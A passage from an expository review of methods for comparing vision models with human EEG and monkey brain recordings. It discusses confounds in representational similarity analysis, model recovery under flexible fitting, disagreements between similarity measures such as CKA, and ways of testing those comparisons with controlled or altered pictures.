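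Teichmann and colleagues also had to estimate scores for individual pictures, because people had judged only one picture of each object. They used CLIP, which improved the predictions for all 66 dimensions, though the overall pattern of results was similar without it. The original scores are better for checking CLIP itself, because the new ones partly reflect CLIP.

Odd-one-out answers also depend on what people think the question means. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked separate groups of students to judge 190 kinds of object by appearance, by use or by where they would find them. They built an RDM from each set of judgements and compared it with EEG while holding the other two RDMs constant. The EEG came from THINGS-EEG, whose participants saw ten pictures a second, and from 19 new participants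 who saw about three a second.

When people judged pictures, their judgements of appearance matched both sets of recordings from 108 milliseconds. Their judgements of use matched from 184 milliseconds in THINGS-EEG and from 160 in the new recordings. Their judgements of where things belong had no detectable match of their own in THINGS-EEG, but had a weak one in the new recordings that began at 384 milliseconds and peaked at 732. The slower pace of the new experiment may have allowed this match to develop, but the experiment also showed each picture three times instead of once, which reduced the noise.

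People can say that a toothbrush belongs in a bathroom, even though their EEG shows little sign of it while they watch a stream of pictures. If a model groups toothbrushes with bathtubs, a mismatch with the EEG is no reason to think the grouping is unlike a human one. *Aligning What EEG Can See* argues more broadly that EEG reveals little of the high-level meaning in a vision model's final layers. For high-level concepts like this one, people's answers are better evidence. EEG still has the advantage of not requiring participants to judge the pictures, since in both experiments they only watched for a change in a small target at the centre of the screen.

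EEG becomes more valuable when developers train models on human judgements. Mahner, Lam and colleagues examined nine models that Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) had trained further to match human similarity judgements. After this training, eight of the nine had more widely shared dimensions, and the models better predicted both odd-one-out choices and activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex. The improvement on the macaque recordings is more informative because the models had not been trained on them, whereas the training had targeted judgements like the odd-one-out choices. EEG could provide the same kind of independent check in people, and the single-concept procedure could show whether the training had improved the model's concept of "animal" or only something that tends to occur with it.

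## Ruling out a match for the wrong reason

A network that recognises animals by the grass under them can score well against people's EEG if animals and grass appear together in the test pictures. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built networks that depend on even stranger features, and some of them got the same RSA scores as ordinary vision models. The first of their four studies uses two systems simple enough to work through by hand, and the last uses pictures from earlier comparisons of networks with the human brain.

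### The mimic and modulation effects

In Study 1, two numbers describe each object, so every object is a point on a plane. One system compares two objects by the straight-line distance between their points, and the other by the angle between them, measured at the origin. Both systems first received birds and bicycles, which formed clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 units and 76 degrees apart, so both systems separated the clusters and their geometries were highly correlated. Both systems then received dogs and aeroplanes, with clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, and the correlation was low.

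Dujmović and colleagues use this example to define two effects. The mimic effect is a high score between systems that respond to different features, which happens when the distances between the test pictures are similar for both sets of features. The modulation effect is a change in the score when the pictures change but the systems don't.

To mimic a geometry closely, a confound has to both predict the category and put the categories at roughly the right distances from one another. Suppose the pictures of a dog, cat, car and bus from the section on similarity structure each have a small mark, and a network responds only to the mark's distance from the left edge. If the marks are at 1, 2, 8 and 10 centimetres, in that order, the network's distances rank exactly as the invented EEG distances do, so Spearman's correlation is 1.00, compared with 0.60 for the model in the original example. If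 the marks move to 1, 10, 2 and 8 centimetres, the same network scores −0.49.

In Study 2, Dujmović and colleagues did something similar with real networks. They trained VGG-16 to sort photographs into ten categories and measured how far apart the network placed the categories. They then trained more copies on the same photographs, after adding to each photograph a single pixel whose position depended on its category. In one version, the distances between pixel positions correlated at more than 0.90 with the normal network's distances between categories. In other versions, the two sets of distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

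The copies learned to rely on the pixel, classifying pictures perfectly when it was present and almost at chance when it was missing. With the pixels in the matching positions, RSA scores between these copies and the normal network were close to the noise ceiling, about as high as between two normally trained networks. The other layouts scored much lower, and every layout scored low on pictures without the pixel. The high scores therefore came from the positions of the pixels rather than from ordinary features the copies had also learned.

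Study 3 compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures from eight categories. Dujmović and colleagues trained new networks on the same pictures with a white patch of five by five pixels added. They placed the patches so that the distances between the categories' patch positions mirrored the distances between categories in the recordings. These networks, which relied on the patch, matched the recordings as well as networks trained on ImageNet did, and scored higher when the researchers compared individual pictures instead of category averages.

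Ordinary photographs aren't arranged to copy brain data, so the researchers dropped that step in Study 4. They used 92 pictures of human and animal faces and bodies, and of natural and artificial objects. They placed the pixels according to the category hierarchy alone, with animate things close together and faces closer to each other than to bodies. Across five such layouts, the pixel-reading networks on average matched responses in human inferior temporal cortex as well as normally trained networks did. Scores were significantly lower when the pixel positions were random.

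Study 4 is the most relevant to EEG because most picture sets, including THINGS, have a hierarchy of this kind. Dogs are more like cats than like ships in shape, colour, texture and usual background, so each of these properties could produce a similar geometry.

Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their studies don't show that a confound produced any published match. The marks they added to the images identified the category perfectly, which few natural confounds do. In Studies 3 and 4, only the networks saw the marks, whereas in an EEG experiment the people and the model normally see the same pictures. But a network that is almost useless without a white patch can match a brain as well as a normal network does, so a high RSA score is weak evidence about which features a model uses.

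### Geometry and content

One reply is that geometry matters regardless of what produces it, because it determines what later processing stages can read out. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain that different sets of neurons can produce the same geometry, and that the geometry determines how well an ideal observer could perform in a range of perceptual tasks. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) similarly connects geometry to what linear readouts, which are biologically plausible, can decode. According to *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), if a linear decoder succeeds, a neuron that receives enough of the activity pattern could read out the same information.

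This reply is correct for the pictures in the test. A linear readout from a patch-reading network would separate animals from vehicles on every picture with a patch. It would fail once the patches were removed, and the researchers could not have predicted this from the original geometry. Dujmović and colleagues agree that ignoring how information is spread over neurons is useful, but they object that geometry also ignores which property of the picture the information comes from.

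Systems can also perform the same task with different geometries. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four units that respond to directions on a circle. Each unit responds most to its preferred direction and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away. If the preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each of those four directions activates one unit, and neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0. If all the preferred directions rotate by 45 degrees, each of the same four directions activates two units equally, and the similarity between neighbours rises to 0.5. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases.

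The same thing happened in 1,000 small networks that Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten character. The orientation at which a network's preferences settled was not clearly related to how well it reproduced the pictures (r = 0.03). But the more two networks' preferences differed, the less similar their geometries were (r = −0.91). In the researchers' simpler model, the effect shrank as the number of broadly tuned units grew, so it may be small in large networks.

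Dujmović and colleagues recount a 1990s debate among philosophers about geometry and meaning in a supplement titled *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*. Paul Churchland had proposed that the brain represents a thing as a position in a space of neural activity, so comparing positions would show whether two people represent it alike. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that no two brains have the same neurons and connections, so there is no shared space in which to compare positions. Laakso and Cottrell then compared the inputs' positions relative to one another and found that networks with different numbers of units arranged the same inputs similarly, which Churchland thought settled the dispute.

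Fodor and Lepore objected that matching positions can have different meanings. Suppose one person represents a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another represents it as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people think of it very differently.

The disagreement is about what gives a representation its content. Externalists hold that content depends on what the representation responds to in the world. On that view, a network that responds to patches and a monkey that responds to animals have representations with different contents, however similar their geometries. Holists hold that content consists of the relations among representations, so the same geometry means the same content. Holists still have to account for the modulation effect, because the relations can match on one set of pictures and differ on another.

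Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that existing findings already show that geometry can match when content does not. People recognise objects mainly by shape, yet some networks that rely heavily on texture have geometries similar to that of human inferior temporal cortex, perhaps because objects with similar shapes often have similar textures.

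The externalist view is more useful for checking a model's concepts, because how a model will treat a cow in a car park depends on the features it uses.

### When the true model does not win

Encoding models have a further problem, because fitting the weights can make different models hard to tell apart. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured this with a model-recovery study, in which the researchers know which model produced the data. They used the odd-one-out task and 20 vision models:

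1. They fitted a linear transformation of each model's embeddings to 4.5 million human answers.
2. They adjusted the randomness of each model's choices to match that of people, whose answers agree with the majority of other people 67.8% of the time.
3. They chose one model as the source and had it generate answers to new sets of three pictures.
4. They fitted all 20 models to these synthetic answers from scratch, then tested how well each predicted answers about pictures left out of the fitting.
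5. They repeated this with every model as the source, running 600 simulations for each amount of data.

If the analysis worked perfectly, the source would always predict its own data best. Guessing would identify the source 5% of the time. The analysis was right less than 20% of the time with a few thousand answers, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million.

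Avitan and Golan also added ten more models and tested a broader question, whether the source model had learned from category labels, from captions or without either. Even then, the analysis identified the type of training correctly only 73.7% of the time. The errors were systematic, since the ResNet-50 version of CLIP often came out as the best match for data that another model had produced.

Fitting changed the models' geometries and moved them all towards the human one, which was a bigger problem than differences in the number of fitted weights. Recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every model to 500 dimensions. The two systems described earlier devote 99% of their neurons to different signals. If people weight the two signals equally, fitting can turn both systems into the same equal mixture. Without noise, their predictions would then be identical, so no amount of data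 could show which system was the source.

The models that changed most during fitting were among the hardest to recover. One likely reason is that the fitting penalised large changes. A model that started far from the human geometry would have to make the same large change again to predict its own synthetic data, while a rival that started closer would need a smaller one. Models were also harder to recover if their fitted embeddings spread the variance over many dimensions.

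Restricting the fit made the source easier to identify but lowered prediction accuracy on the human answers. With the most flexible fit, several models came close to the noise ceiling on those answers, and none was significantly better than all the others. A researcher who cares only about prediction would choose the most flexible fit, even though it is the worst for telling the models apart.

Avitan and Golan did not test EEG or any other brain data, and they say their results can't show how severe the problem is there. An odd-one-out answer is a single choice among three pictures, while an EEG response contains thousands of voltages. Those voltages could help distinguish models, but they are noisy, and neighbouring electrodes record much the same mixture of signals. The 80% figure therefore doesn't carry over to EEG, but the reasoning does, because EEG encoding models also fit linear weights,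 which can hide differences between embeddings. We would expect near-ties like those on THINGS-EEG2 if this were happening, but they could also arise because the EEG depends mostly on features that all the models share.

RSA without fitted weights should be less prone to this problem. Avitan and Golan note that Schütt and colleagues used it to identify brain areas from subsets of real brain recordings. But no method can pick the true source in a real experiment, because that source is a human brain and the candidates are all vision models.

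### Measures that disagree

The choice of similarity measure can also determine which model appears to match best. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with recordings from monkeys that were judging either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Different measures gave different results for which networks were most similar to the recordings, and even for whether most of the networks were a good match.

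Cloos and colleagues then tested whether a high similarity score guarantees that data contain the same task information as the recordings. They adjusted random numbers to raise their similarity to the recordings and, as the score rose, checked whether a decoder could extract information about the monkeys' task from this artificial data. With one set of recordings, linear regression and centred kernel alignment (CKA) gave scores close to 1 even though the artificial data contained less information than the recordings about whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion. CKA correlates two tables of similarities, much as RSA does. Ridge regression could also give high scores to data lacking task information, even when the researchers tested it on conditions left out of the fitting.

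There was also no general threshold for a good score. In another set of recordings, the score at which the artificial data contained most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

CKA can miss important information because it depends mostly on the strongest signals. Suppose a model reproduces every component of a brain response except one, which it replaces with noise of equal variance. If the components have variances λᵢ and the model lacks component k, Cloos and colleagues show that

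CKA ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

If the response to the background has a variance of 9 and the response to animals a variance of 1, a model that lacks the animal response still scores 81/82, or 0.99, because the measure squares the variances. Normalised Bures similarity, which doesn't square them, gives 0.90.

This can reverse the order of two models. Suppose the brain response has six components with variances of 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Extending the approximation to several missing components gives these scores:

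| Model | What it lacks | CKA | Normalised Bures similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The component with variance 2 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| B | Three components with variance 1 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

CKA ranks B first and normalised Bures similarity ranks A first, although both scores are correct. A measure that gives more weight to weak components is useful if the concept of interest has only a small effect on the EEG. But weak components are also more likely to be noise, so researchers should first check that these components recur when people see the same pictures again.

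Even within RSA, the choice of distance can change the conclusion. Grujičić describes an fMRI study of faces seen from different angles. With correlation distance, the data favoured the hypothesis that each neuron prefers a single angle. With Euclidean distance, the hypothesis that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views fitted the data equally well. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) also warns that RSA can mislead when some features dominate a network's representation.

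Researchers should therefore choose a measure that suits their question before they see the scores. If the question concerns one category distinction, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* offers a narrower measure. It decodes a classification decision for each picture from each system's responses, then correlates the two sets of decisions. This prevents unrelated features from dominating the score, though the decisions may still depend on a confound.

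### Pictures that separate the features

A match is good evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have failed had the claim been false. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses an argument by Bowers and colleagues that many well-known comparisons between people and networks don't meet this standard. Testing the background-colour network on cows in fields and trucks on roads doesn't meet it either, because the network would pass whether or not it had the concept of an animal.

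Choosing better pictures can make the test much harder to pass, which is a good use of the modulation effect. If the pictures show two cows on grass and two trucks on a road, a system that responds only to the object and one that responds only to the background produce identical RDMs, with a correlation of 1.00. If the pictures instead show one of each combination (a cow on grass, a cow on a road, a truck on grass and a truck on a road), their RDMs correlate at −0.50. With many pictures of each combination, the correlation would approach zero.

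Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, tested how backgrounds affect scores on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well they predict activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex. Using recordings of responses to objects on random backgrounds, they fitted the weights in the usual way, then tested four networks on 168 pairs of pictures that had the same object in the same position but different backgrounds. The networks predicted the neurons' activity fairly well when given the picture the monkey had seen, but the score fell by more than half when they were given the other picture in the pair.

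Some of this drop is expected. If the monkeys' neurons respond to backgrounds, even a perfect copy of their visual system would do worse when given a different background from the one they saw. The drop still shows that much of a score meant to measure object recognition depended on something other than the object. Researchers can't attribute all of the remaining score to object recognition either, because the two pictures also share the object's texture.

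EEG researchers can use the same approach. Kidder and colleagues balanced shape against animacy, and a similar experiment could balance objects against backgrounds. It would require new recordings, because the standard THINGS-EEG2 test set has only one picture of each concept. The researchers would also have to avoid introducing another confound. For example, if they paste cows into car parks but use ordinary photographs of cows in fields, a network could learn to detect the pasted edges.

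A researcher who doesn't know which features are confounded can instead choose pictures on which two models disagree most. Dujmović and colleagues recommend these "controversial" pictures, along with testing on a wider variety of picture sets. A later version of their work, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), again calls for RSA studies that vary the pictures for theoretical reasons. Controlled pictures can rule out a suspected confound, and controversial ones can rule out at least one of the competing models, but neither can rule out a feature that nobody varied and that all the models use.

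### Simple baselines and shared variance

When new recordings are impractical, using an untrained model as a baseline can help show how much of a match depends on training. Similar pictures tend to produce similar responses in almost any network. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a CKA score of 0.99 for two ResNets with random weights, compared with 0.95 for a pretrained ResNet and a version fine-tuned on similar pictures. Correcting for the similarity of the input pictures lowered the scores to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes the same problem with RSA.

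Useful baselines for EEG include pixels, edge and contrast measures, colour layout and the untrained copy of the model recommended earlier. If the trained model matches the EEG responses better than all of these, simple visual similarity cannot explain the whole match, but a learned confound still could. For example, the model might have learned to recognise grass by its texture, and comparing it with an untrained copy would not rule this out.

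Variance partitioning measures how much a model adds to a baseline. Suppose that, on pictures left out of the fitting, colour layout explains 10% of the variance in the EEG, the model's embeddings explain 12%, and the two together explain 13%. The calculation is

- model only: 13 − 10 = 3%
- colour layout only: 13 − 12 = 1%
- shared: 10 + 12 − 13 = 9%.

Colour layout can therefore also explain 9% of the model's 12% score, leaving 3% that it can't. The shared 9% could come from colour or from objects that tend to have those colours, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to either colour or object recognition.

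Like the partial correlations for real-world size, this method works only for confounds that researchers have thought of and measured well. Dujmović and colleagues say they know of no statistical method that can completely remove unknown confounds from comparisons that use complex pictures and networks.

### Recovery at the EEG's own noise level

Before comparing models, researchers can test whether their EEG recordings and analysis could identify the right one. They would fit each candidate model to the recordings and treat its predictions as noise-free responses. They would then add realistic noise, given the study's number of participants and image presentations, refit every candidate to this synthetic data from scratch, and count how often the model that generated the data fits best. Nobody appears to have published such a recovery study for comparisons between EEG and vision models.

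Avitan and Golan warn that brain data is harder to simulate than odd-one-out answers because both the signal and the noise are correlated across measurements. Simulated EEG noise must include these correlations. If it were independent at every electrode and time point, it would average out too easily and make recovery look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by taking the noise from the EEG recordings, using the differences between repeated responses to the same picture.

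The larger the true difference between two models, the more likely the better one is to score higher. In the earlier example with ten people, the difference between two models' scores had a standard error of 0.028. If the true difference were 0.05, the better model would score higher about 96% of the time. If it were 0.01, about the size of the gaps between the networks tested in 2022, the better model would score higher only about 64% of the time. With 20 models that close together, the one with the highest score would often not be the best.

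Deliberately wrong models are also worth including, such as a network that relies on background colour. A researcher could simulate EEG from a network that recognises objects and check whether the background-colour network predicts it equally well. If it does, a good score on those pictures cannot show which features a model uses, and showing the same pictures more times may not help. The test is useful even though neither network is a real brain, because it only has to show whether the analysis can separate these two explanations.

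If recovery is poor, a less flexible fit may help. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* separates the effects of training and of reweighting features in nine networks, which shows how much of a match comes from the fitting. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) checked that their model's advantage in predicting monkey neurons remained when the regression used fewer of the model's units. An advantage that appears only with the most flexible fit is less convincing. Recovery simulations can't detect a confound that all the candidates share, so controlled pictures are still needed.

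### Changing the picture to test the prediction

Models that predict the same responses to ordinary photographs can make very different predictions when the photographs change slightly. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted encoding models based on 14 networks to fMRI recordings of four people, using brain regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. The networks predicted the responses nearly equally well.

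For each encoding model, McNeal and Ratan Murty then searched for a small change to the picture that would shift the predicted response as much as possible. A pilot test suggested that people could not see changes of this size, but the changes had large effects on the predictions. These effects differed much more between networks than the prediction scores did. When the researchers shuffled the changes into random noise of the same strength, the predictions barely moved.

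A change designed for one ordinary network usually had little effect on the others, so the networks' equally good predictions depended on different details of the pictures. McNeal and Ratan Murty also tested "robustified" networks, whose training had included such altered pictures. Shifting these networks' predictions required larger, visible changes that made sense to a human viewer. To raise the predicted response of a face region, for example, the search made pictures look more like faces. These changes also carried over better to other networks.

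McNeal and Ratan Murty assumed that an invisible change to a picture would barely affect the brain. This is plausible, but they recorded no new brain responses, so their study didn't test it. EEG could. Suppose a model predicts that changing a picture will shift an electrode's voltage by one standard deviation of the true differences between pictures. With the earlier noise variance of 40 and 80 showings of each version, the standard error of the measured shift is √(40/80 + 40/80) = 1. That is as large as the predicted shift, so a single pair of pictures would reveal little. Averaging over 25 pairs reduces the standard error to 0.2, a fifth of the predicted shift. This would require 4,000 showings per person, which take about 13 minutes at five a second.

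If the EEG voltage doesn't shift when people see the changed image, the model's prediction is wrong, even if the model scored well on ordinary photographs. A shift shows that people's responses are sensitive to the change, but the change may have nothing to do with a concept.

Visible changes are better for testing concepts. A researcher could alter a photograph of a cow in a field until a model classifies it as a vehicle. Turning the grass grey would be enough for the background-colour network, but the cow itself would have to change for a network that recognises cows by their shape. The grey field would also alter people's EEG, because they see the background too. The researcher should therefore train an EEG decoder to separate animals from vehicles on pictures with mixed backgrounds, then apply it to people's responses to the altered photograph. If the decoder still identifies the cow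 as an animal, the background-colour network has failed the test.
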